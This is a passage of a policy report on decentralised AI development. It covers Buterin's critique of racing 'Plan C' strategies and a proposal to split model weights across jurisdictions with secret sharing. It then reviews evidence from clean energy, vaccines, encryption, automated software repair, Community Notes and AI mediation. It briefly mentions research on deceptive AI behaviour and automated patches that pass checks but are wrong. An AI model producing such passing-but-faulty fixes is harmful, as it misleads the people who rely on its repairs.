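In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), Buterin describes a Plan C in which safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. This appears narrower than Alexander's category, which, according to Mowshowitz, includes every plan without a global pause. Buterin also describes SURA as advice to employees, whereas Alexander's definition includes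 companies and countries. They are therefore partly disagreeing about different proposals.

Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's earlier essays, which urged people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised "asymmetric weapons" such as honest argument, which help people with true beliefs more than people with false ones, whereas violence helps whoever is stronger. Buterin argues that Plan C is the opposite of this ideal, because it amounts to saying that "we are the good guys" and so should get powerful AI first. He says he has only medium confidence in his essay.

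EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's argument that if several laboratories followed the plan, the result would be an arms race, since each could see the others' decisions as dangerous. At most one laboratory can be six months ahead of all the others. If three laboratories each consider themselves the careful one and want that lead, all three speed up and at least two fail to get it. They may also give up some of the time they had meant to spend on safety.

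The race is not inevitable, because even in Buterin's description the safety-minded companies pause together. They would need to agree on who belonged to the group and when to stop, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators could help verify that they had. Without such checks, a company that paused would have to trust its rivals' word when they had the most to gain from cheating.

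Even a successful Plan C could leave power concentrated, because a few companies would decide which values a superintelligent system should follow. Buterin adds that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. For employees who cannot accept this, he presents SURA as one option, along with leaving quietly or moving to work devoted entirely to social benefit.

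### Splitting a model across borders

Buterin also suggests a way to build a powerful model without letting one organisation hold all of it. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), a "transparent sandbox" would physically split the model's weights, or trained parameters, across several jurisdictions. Someone who stole only some of the weights would not have the working model.

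Several designs fit this description. The simplest would put a different part of the model in each country, so that it could run only if every site cooperated. A cryptographic technique called secret sharing could instead divide the weights so that any two of three sites, for example, could reconstruct them. Suppose each jurisdiction independently has a 10 per cent chance of coming under hostile control, and that hostile sites work together:

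| Sites needed to run the model | Sites needed to block it | Chance that hostile sites can run it | Chance that hostile sites can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all three sites makes secret misuse very unlikely but gives every country a veto, as with the three signatures in Buterin's computing brake. Requiring three of five sites protects well against both secret misuse and a veto by one country. The figures are too favourable if the jurisdictions are close allies, because pressure on one would probably reach the others.

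Splitting a model's weights among countries does not by itself spread control. Someone still has to decide who may use the model, which requests to refuse, when to retrain it and whether to admit another country. If one secretariat made these decisions, control would again be centralized, however many countries stored the weights. For control to be shared, each jurisdiction would need the right to inspect requests and refuse changes. Even then, a handful of governments would control the model, and people without a say in those governments would gain little.

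The company that trained the model could also undo the scheme by keeping a copy. To prevent this, the split would have to begin during training, or inspectors would have to confirm that no complete copy remained. With those protections, the proposal would be an improvement on a superintelligence owned by one company. However, it would not give more people the ability to produce AI, and relying on a single shared model could expose everyone to the same mistakes.

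### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides can cite the same event as evidence. In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities nobody had foreseen, some of which could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. An advocate of spreading AI could answer that the rest of the world had to rely on a few American organisations to warn it in time.

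The evidence for spreading AI capability would be clearer if outsiders used their own models to uncover or stop an abuse that official auditors had missed. It would also be clearer if countries that lost access to a frontier model could replace it within weeks, and if successful attacks stayed rare after open-weight models acquired dangerous skills. These results would have to hold in biology as well as in software, because Barnett and Scher's objection holds if defence fails in even one field.

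If a small group used a widely available model to cause mass deaths despite prompt and well-funded defence, that would be strong evidence for central prevention. So would repeated near misses in which only surveillance or restricted access had prevented disaster. Falling training costs are harder to interpret, because they make both misuse and evasion of central controls easier.

Evidence of gradual disempowerment would be a decline in human influence while many AI companies still compete. For example, wages might make up a shrinking share of income, or officials might almost never overrule an AI system's recommendation. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wants governments to require reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated. These reports could reveal part of this trend early.

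The case for Plan C would be stronger if leading laboratories gave up a commercial advantage to pause together and let outsiders verify the pause. Buterin's prediction would gain support if each laboratory cited the others' carelessness as its reason to speed up. If insiders and embedded evaluators repeatedly stopped abuses that competitors and the public knew nothing about, that would be a reason to put more effort into internal checks than into wider access.

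## Historical cases: clean energy, vaccines and encryption

Governments, charities and engineers tried to speed up the development of protective technologies for decades before Buterin proposed d/acc. Their work on clean energy, vaccines and encryption has a long enough record to be judged by the three-link test. Clean energy, which Sandbrink and colleagues took as their precedent, also has the clearest theory of how steering technological development works.

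### Why research follows the market

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can produce the same goods with clean or dirty inputs, such as solar or coal power. Researchers work on whichever pays better. The relative profit from clean research is:

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

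Here c and d stand for clean and dirty. The chance that research succeeds is η, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers producing it, and A is the productivity the technology has already reached. The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how heavily production relies on machines.

A higher price for a sector's output attracts research, and so does a larger workforce, because more people will use a new machine. Research also goes to the technology that is already more productive, because inventors build on earlier inventions. Coal's head start therefore attracts more research, which extends its lead. In the model, if clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes and clean technology starts far enough behind, all research goes into dirty technology until the environment collapses.

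Suppose that research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, that α is one third, and that a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one input cuts its relative use by 4 per cent. The profit ratio is then roughly the square of the productivity ratio. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns a quarter as much, and a subsidy has to more than quadruple its profits to attract researchers. If clean technology then improves by 10 per cent a year while dirty technology does not improve, it catches up in about eight years and the subsidy can end. If the government waits until clean technology is only a third as productive, the subsidy has to raise profits ninefold and last about twelve years.

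Temporary support for clean technology can have a permanent effect, and delay is harmful. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax alone would have to be excessively high to both cut emissions and redirect research. But a temporary subsidy is enough only if clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently. If production needs both inputs together, only an end to growth prevents environmental disaster.

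This condition limits how far the result applies to defensive technology. Solar power can replace coal in the same market and eventually win customers on price. But a vaccine for a pandemic that has not happened does not replace a product people already buy, so its backers may have to keep funding it however good it becomes.

### What the European carbon market changed

In 2005 the European Union began requiring more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hold tradable permits for their carbon emissions. The scheme covered only large installations to limit administrative costs, so a company with several small plants could escape the rules even if it was as big as a regulated competitor.

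Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this quirk to estimate the market's effect on invention. They matched regulated companies with unregulated ones that had similar resources and patent histories, then compared how each group's patenting changed after 2005. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the price of oil.

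Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that the EU carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2 per cent among the 3,428 regulated companies in their matched sample, or by 9.1 per cent across all 5,500 or so regulated companies. Because these companies hold only a small share of patents, the market increased total low-carbon patenting at the European Patent Office by less than 1 per cent and accounted for about 2 per cent of the surge after 2005. Regulated companies did not cut back on other inventions, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that 12,000 likely suppliers and buyers of the technology responded to the market.

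The design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, though it assumes that the matched companies would otherwise have followed similar paths. The study also covers only the market's first five years, when a permit for a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €10 on average and sometimes almost nothing. Companies made most of their early emissions cuts by burning gas instead of coal, which needed no new technology. The record of an American market for sulphur dioxide permits is even less encouraging, because patenting of technologies to control the pollutant fell steeply after the market opened in 1995.

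Stronger incentives may do more. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews ample evidence that innovation responds to higher fuel and energy prices. The carbon market passes the first part of the test, but its effect was far too small to explain what happened to solar power.

### Cheap panels from one country

In *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), the economist Max Roser reports that the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. The price fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of installed capacity. Governments created much of the early demand. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. These programmes probably made solar power cheap sooner, but nobody can say by how many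 years because there is no comparable world without them.

Solar panel production moved to China as prices fell. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, credits China with lowering costs worldwide. According to its *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, China invested over $50 billion in new capacity from 2011, ten times as much as Europe.

The industry also consolidated within China. In 2012, American duties and European trade investigations closed foreign markets, and hundreds of Chinese solar companies stopped operating. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Beijing then rescued the industry with large domestic installation targets. By 2024 China was producing 93.2 per cent of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. It also made 96.6 per cent of the wafers cut from it, 92.3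 per cent of the cells and 86.4 per cent of the finished modules.

The HHI for wafers is at least 96.6², or about 9,300, if each country is treated as a single seller. The HHI calculated by company would be much lower because many Chinese manufacturers compete with one another, but one government can restrict all of their exports.

The IEA has modelled what would happen if other countries lost these exports. pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that factories outside China could "in theory" have met most non-Chinese demand in 2024 at the final stages of solar and battery production. But solar module factories need wafers, and China has 95 per cent of wafer capacity, according to the IEA's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness*.

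New solar factories outside China would face a large cost disadvantage. Energy and labour account for 65 per cent of the cost gap in wafers and polysilicon, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reports an IEA forecast that China will still have over 90 per cent of solar manufacturing capacity in 2030, despite American and Indian efforts to diversify.

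Buyers of solar panels still gain some independence. A country that imports gas can lose electricity soon after its supplier cuts it off, while panels that nobody can disable remotely keep working for decades. A ban on panel exports would mainly stop the country from adding more.

### Paying for vaccines in advance

A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries may build a factory and then find that its customers cannot pay. Even if they can, they may bargain the price down to the cost of making another dose, leaving nothing to recover the investment. Governments or donors can reduce both risks with an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a vaccine at an agreed price if it works.

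In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each could receive $225 million through a $3.50 supplement on its early doses. The supplement would cover:

$225 million ÷ $3.50 ≈ 64 million doses.

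So the company would earn up to $7 a dose on about a fifth of its 300 million doses, which helped pay for the factory, and $3.50 or less on the rest.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The pneumococcal vaccine also spread faster in poor countries than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. However, Kremer was a leading advocate of the idea, and a comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence of the commitment's effect. Several pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development when the programme began, so it probably did more to expand factories than to encourage invention. Two companies supplied nearly all the programme's doses for its first decade.

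During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments used purchase commitments on a much larger scale. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, started in May 2020 and backed several vaccines that used different techniques, since any of them might fail. It paid some companies' development costs and ordered doses from others. Pfizer, for example, would receive $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and the doses had been delivered. Manufacturers began production before the trials ended, at the risk of having to throw the doses away.

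British regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years in the 1960s. Purchase commitments were only part of the reason the Covid-19 vaccine came faster. Researchers had studied messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years, and high infection rates helped the trials produce results quickly. Pfizer took no American government money for development, so it might have produced the vaccine as quickly without a purchase commitment, though perhaps in smaller quantities.

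Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office. Vaccines still prevented an estimated 14.4 million Covid-19 deaths in their first year of use, according to a 2022 study by Oliver Watson and colleagues in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. This estimate compares the actual rollout with a world without vaccines, so it doesn't show how many lives the advance orders saved by making vaccines arrive sooner.

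### Who received the first doses

On 9 April 2021 the World Health Organization reported that countries had administered over 700 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. More than 87 per cent had gone to high-income and upper-middle-income countries, and 0.2 per cent to low-income countries, which have about 9 per cent of the world's people.

The purchase commitments contributed to this inequality. They encouraged companies to build factories, but they also reserved the early output for the governments that had signed. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. It had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted vaccine exports when infections surged there. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if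 COVAX had met its target of vaccinating 20 per cent of each country's population by the end of 2021.

Spreading vaccine production was harder than sharing doses. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share the know-how other manufacturers needed. Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO-backed programme, worked from public information and announced a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine in February 2022. By then richer countries had been vaccinating people for over a year. Permission to copy a defensive technology is of limited use in an emergency if nobody nearby has the factories and experience to make it.

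### Encryption without a trusted keyholder

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key first. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it, so strangers can communicate securely without sending a secret key by courier. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had discovered similar methods a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997, so the public first got the technology through academic publication.

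The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible combinations. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one of these keys in eight days with borrowed computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as many combinations.

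In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of the key, and police with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in. Clipper would have protected callers from criminals and foreign spies, so it might have counted as defensive under DTD. It failed Buterin's test because users had to trust the agencies holding the key.

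Hardly anyone outside government bought telephones with the Clipper chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the police access while keeping the encryption. Foreign customers also had little reason to want a telephone that American officials could unlock. The government abandoned the chip within a few years. Government funding and purchases could not create a market when people had alternatives they trusted more.

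One alternative was PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 and which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Software companies lobbied against the export rules, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged them in court, where a federal judge held that source code was protected speech. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but products weakened to comply with them remained in use. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick more than a third of websites with trusted certificates into using the old export-grade keys.

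### Free certificates

Encryption was now legal but still not universal. Before setting up a secure connection, a browser needs a certificate, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority, to confirm that it has reached the real website. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Installing it could take an administrator over an hour. That year, 55 to 70 per cent of page loads were still unencrypted.

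People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan helped create a non-profit to solve this problem. Its service, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in December 2015 and issues free certificates without human involvement. A program on the website's server requests a certificate and puts a file specified by Let's Encrypt on the site. Let's Encrypt then checks for the file to confirm that the applicant controls the address. The program can later renew the certificate automatically.

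The share of connections worldwide that were encrypted rose from below 30 per cent to around 80 per cent in about five years, according to *10 years* (ISRG, 2025), a review by the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a starting figure of 39 per cent of page loads. The increase is large by either figure, but Aas says Let's Encrypt cannot claim all the credit.

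Let's Encrypt's own certificates directly account for little of the encrypted traffic. In 2019 they protected 3.6 per cent of new secure connections made by users of a test version of Firefox. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, 75 per cent had previously used another certificate authority. Free certificates probably made more difference to small sites, since most small sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never used encryption before. Browser makers also pushed sites to encrypt by marking unencrypted ones as insecure.

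Encryption makes it harder for someone on the network to read or alter what people send, but a website that uses it can still be fraudulent. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites were using encryption by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues also acknowledge that the certificate system is only as secure as its weakest authority, because a browser will accept a false certificate from any authority it trusts.

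### One issuer, several measures

Let's Encrypt is now by far the largest issuer. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, calculates that it issued 54.5 per cent of certificates in the four weeks to 19 June 2026. Together with Google and Amazon, which also issue free certificates, it issued 77.2 per cent. The analysis's shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of about 3,400. The market was already concentrated in 2015, when Comodo claimed 36.4 per cent and Symantec had 31.2 per cent. Those two shares alone contribute about 2,300 to the index, although the 2015 figures were counted differently.

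Counting certificates exaggerates Let's Encrypt's position, because its certificates expire after 90 days or less and each renewal adds to the count. But W3Techs (2026), which counts websites, gives it an even larger share, 67.5 per cent of sites with a known issuer in September 2026. W3Techs' *Market share quarterly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) shows Let's Encrypt jumping from 6.4 to 63.3 per cent between April 2023 and January 2025, but this is probably a change of label. Over the same period IdenTrust, which had vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, fell from 53.5 to 0.1 per cent, and their combined share rose only from 59.9 to 63.4 per cent.

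Let's Encrypt ranked third by actual use in Firefox in June 2025, behind Google and DigiCert, according to Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis*. Firefox has under 3 per cent of the browser market, so the ranking may not represent most people's browsing.

Let's Encrypt also has less control than its large market share might suggest. Its software is open source, and the protocol for requesting certificates is a public standard, so a website can often switch to another certificate authority with a small change of settings. Browser and operating system makers have more power, because they decide which authorities to trust. In 2018 browsers stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, a former market leader, after it had issued some improperly, and Symantec disappeared from the market. That decision may well have protected users, but it was made by a few companies, including Google, which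 also runs a competing certificate authority.

### Wider access, concentrated production

| Case | Did it change what people built? | Did defence improve? | Did control become less concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | Yes, though the carbon market's effect was small | Yes, clean power became much cheaper | Access spread, but manufacturing concentrated in China |
| Vaccines | Probably, mainly through earlier and larger production | Yes, substantially | No, a few companies and rich buyers controlled early supply |
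| Clipper chip | Barely | No | No, federal agencies would have held the keys |
| Web encryption | Yes, though Let's Encrypt's own share of the change is uncertain | Yes, for data in transit | Partly, since anyone can get a certificate but browser makers decide which authorities to trust |

Access to clean energy and web encryption widened while production stayed concentrated or became more so, partly for the same reasons. Large solar factories and automated certificate systems lower the cost of each extra unit, which brings in more users but makes it hard for small producers to compete. A programme that pays for the cheapest possible defence may therefore concentrate supply among a few producers.

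Dependence on a supplier matters more when users cannot replace it quickly. A website can often change its certificate authority within a day. A country without solar wafer factories would need years to build them, and a country without vaccines in early 2021 could only wait. Funders who want to spread control could pay for open standards and spare factories as well as the product, even if this raises the price.

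Four cases are too few to show how often steering succeeds, and three of them are familiar largely because the technology worked. Clipper is the deliberate exception. A fair estimate would need a list of attempts made before anyone knew the results, including the vaccines and energy technologies that governments funded and then dropped. The evidence about what would have happened without steering is also uneven. Only the carbon-market study has a well-matched comparison group, and it found the smallest effect.

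The cases also differ in how opponents respond. People trying to break encryption can study the defence and adapt, whereas viruses evolve without a plan and coal plants do not adapt to exploit weaknesses in solar panels. Encryption has held up partly because a slightly longer key requires very little extra computation from the defender but vastly more from the attacker, though Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026) links the December 2026 call for stronger standards to advances in AI. A hospital repairing old software or filtering its air has no comparable mathematical advantage.

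## Experiments and trials: do defensive tools work?

Researchers can test newer tools by comparing people or programs that have them with others that do not. Such tests are more direct than the evidence from solar power, because nobody can observe how solar would have developed without subsidies. Researchers have tested several tools that d/acc's supporters favour, including automatic software repair, shared fact-checking, AI mediation and germ-killing lamps. The tests vary greatly in quality, and most measure intermediate outcomes rather than the harm that people want to prevent.

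### Software that repairs software

Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. The organisers tested their systems on 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Most of the flaws were planted by hand and modelled on past mistakes. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and the systems worked alone for about 143 hours.

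Most of the systems combined two methods of finding flaws. One is fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. In the other, a language model reads the code, picks out suspicious passages and writes an input meant to trigger a flaw. An input that causes a crash proves the flaw is real. The system then has a language model write a patch, rebuilds the program, checks that the same input no longer crashes it and usually runs the project's own tests. If the patch fails, the system tries again.

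Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers any success, not only repairs. According to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, a task could also be proving that a flaw exists or correctly judging an existing report. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, which works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws, although that total includes seven teams duplicating one another's work.

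Attackers could run the same systems. If both sides found the same 54 flaws and defenders installed every patch immediately, attackers could still target the 11 that the systems found but could not repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out such flaws.

Cen Zhang and colleagues studied the final in *SoK*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the blockchain paper with the same short title. For comparison, they ran simpler tools on the same flaws in the laboratory. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, correctly repaired 33, so about half of the challenge needed no specialised system. But six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably because their language models could infer the structure of complicated inputs.

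The scores are weaker evidence of which team had the best methods, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably contributed to the failure of the second- and third-placed systems.

Experts read the patches that had passed the automatic checks and judged 38 to 46 per cent of those from Claude Code and another simple agent to be wrong. For the two top-scoring systems, the figure was 16 to 21 per cent. One faulty patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A hospital that installed such patches without review could fix a security flaw but introduce a malfunction.

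### Open code that few could run

DARPA released four of the systems as open-source software on the day of the announcement and promised the other three within weeks. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines on a cloud service that the organisers had since shut down. Some teams had added versions that could run on one machine, but nobody could easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's repair tool.

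Chin and colleagues built a common framework to solve this and adapted the winning system to it. When run on eight open-source projects, the adapted system found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious. So the technology could work outside the contest, but publishing the code had not been enough to make it usable. Most of the technology also depended on frontier companies, since about 94 per cent of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open-source model it had adapted itself.

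The teams have continued to repair real software. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 of a $1.4 million follow-up prize fund. Trail of Bits has also worked with the American health department to fix flaws in medical devices. But Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission to use the system. Operators may still receive fixes to common open-source components through their suppliers. None of these figures counts break-ins, so they are evidence that code was repaired but not that fewer attacks succeeded.

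### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, the correction scheme on X, has a better record of tests among ordinary users. To find notes that appeal across political divides, an algorithm fits this equation to contributors' ratings of proposed notes:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously a user tends to rate, and fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. fₙ is the note's slant, and iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after the algorithm adjusts for their viewpoints. X displays the note if iₙ is high enough.

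Suppose the average rating is 0.5, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. All 80 left-leaning raters call one note helpful and all 20 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. It has 80 per cent approval, but its slant explains every rating, so iₙ is 0. Another note gets 70 per cent approval on each side. Its slant is 0 and iₙ is 0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower total approval.

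X does not choose at random which posts get notes, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which received one. For each of these 6,757, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose earlier reposts, likes, replies and views had followed a similar path. They estimate that a note cut later reposts by 46.1 per cent and later views by 13.5 per cent.

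As a basic check of the method, the researchers pretended that the notes had appeared an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect during that hour. But the comparison posts had failed to get a note, perhaps because some were less misleading, and people might have shared them differently anyway.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares changes in sharing before and after a community note appeared, and finds 62 per cent fewer reposts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team first reported a reduction of about this size but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes probably reduce sharing once people can see them, but their effect across the platform is much less certain.

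### Arriving after most of the sharing

Slaughter and colleagues find that notes reduced reposts by 46.1 per cent after they appeared, but by only 11.6 per cent over a post's whole life. The difference suggests that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. If half of the reposts were still to come, the same note would cut the total by about 23 per cent.

Notes take time because somebody has to write them and enough people have to rate them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that the first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post. In a sample of health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 per cent never received enough votes for a verdict.

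AI can speed up note-writing. In September 2025 X began letting outsiders connect AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors still rated. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users all rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, with the largest difference near the centre.

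Yet X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI rate was lower partly because the program had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes often came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to be conclusive. Ratings also measure truth imperfectly, since people may prefer a note because it is clear and calm.

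The company now runs the largest AI writer itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the scheme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this program wrote 52 per cent of displayed notes in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60 per cent of the time. Helpful notes per day have risen by 86 per cent since AI writers were introduced. Neither study measures whether faster notes have reduced sharing.

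### Who runs Community Notes

One program writes more than half of the displayed notes, so the Nakamoto coefficient for authorship is 1. Authorship was already concentrated when people wrote the notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024. But authors don't control which notes appear, because human raters must approve every note, including those written by the company's program.

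The company exercises control through its rules, which determine which posts AI writers can see, how many notes they may submit, and what kinds of note can appear. Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that X stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022. X resumed later that year, but the notes still cannot earn the "helpful" status needed for display. X had a reasonable motive, since raters often thought such notes unnecessary, but it could change the rules again for a worse reason.

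X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can detect some kinds of interference. If X changed the rules, they could calculate which notes would have qualified under the old ones. But they could not show those notes to X's users or keep the scheme running if its owner closed it. The idea is easier to spread, and Miller and colleagues note that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, although each company still controls its own.

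### Drafting common ground

Community Notes finds statements that opponents already accept, while the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to write new ones. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate.

Members of a group first write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly people would endorse them. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in experiments comparing the system's statements with those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements. The original team found similar results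 in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, though this is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and a popular statement can still be wrong. The machine does not give participants facts, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so a badly informed group could agree on a bad policy. The philosopher Volpe objects that a system trained to maximise consensus may distort deliberation, whose purpose is to let people reason freely together. For instance, if workers and employers disagree about pay, a statement both can accept may leave out the conflict that matters most.

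Later work has mainly explored possible uses. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers settings from informal online discussion to official policymaking, and suggests that an AI mediator could clarify disagreements before a vote. *Habermolt* (2026) treats human attention as the remaining obstacle, because people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, and explores delegating this work to AI representatives. Delegation might let more people take part, but it could also cause the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear if citizens stopped keeping track of what their representatives agreed to.

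Whoever runs the mediator chooses what it optimises and which drafts the group sees. An assembly could limit this power by using several mediators from different suppliers and letting members write a rival statement. The 2024 experiments tested whether people liked the resulting statements and whether their views moved closer together, but not whether a government would act on an agreement it disliked.

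### Clean air and fewer infections

Far-ultraviolet light kills microbes, and its wavelength of about 222 nanometres is short enough that exposure within recommended limits apparently doesn't harm skin or eyes. People can therefore stay in a room while lamps disinfect its air. This appeals to d/acc's supporters because it could protect people from a new disease before anyone has identified it.

Researchers measure the effect of far-UVC lamps in equivalent air changes per hour, the rate of fresh-air ventilation that would remove microbes equally fast. In one room-sized chamber, lamps achieved between 35 and 184, according to a summary in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026). Even at the lower rate, the number of airborne microbes would halve about every 1.2 minutes if the air is well mixed.

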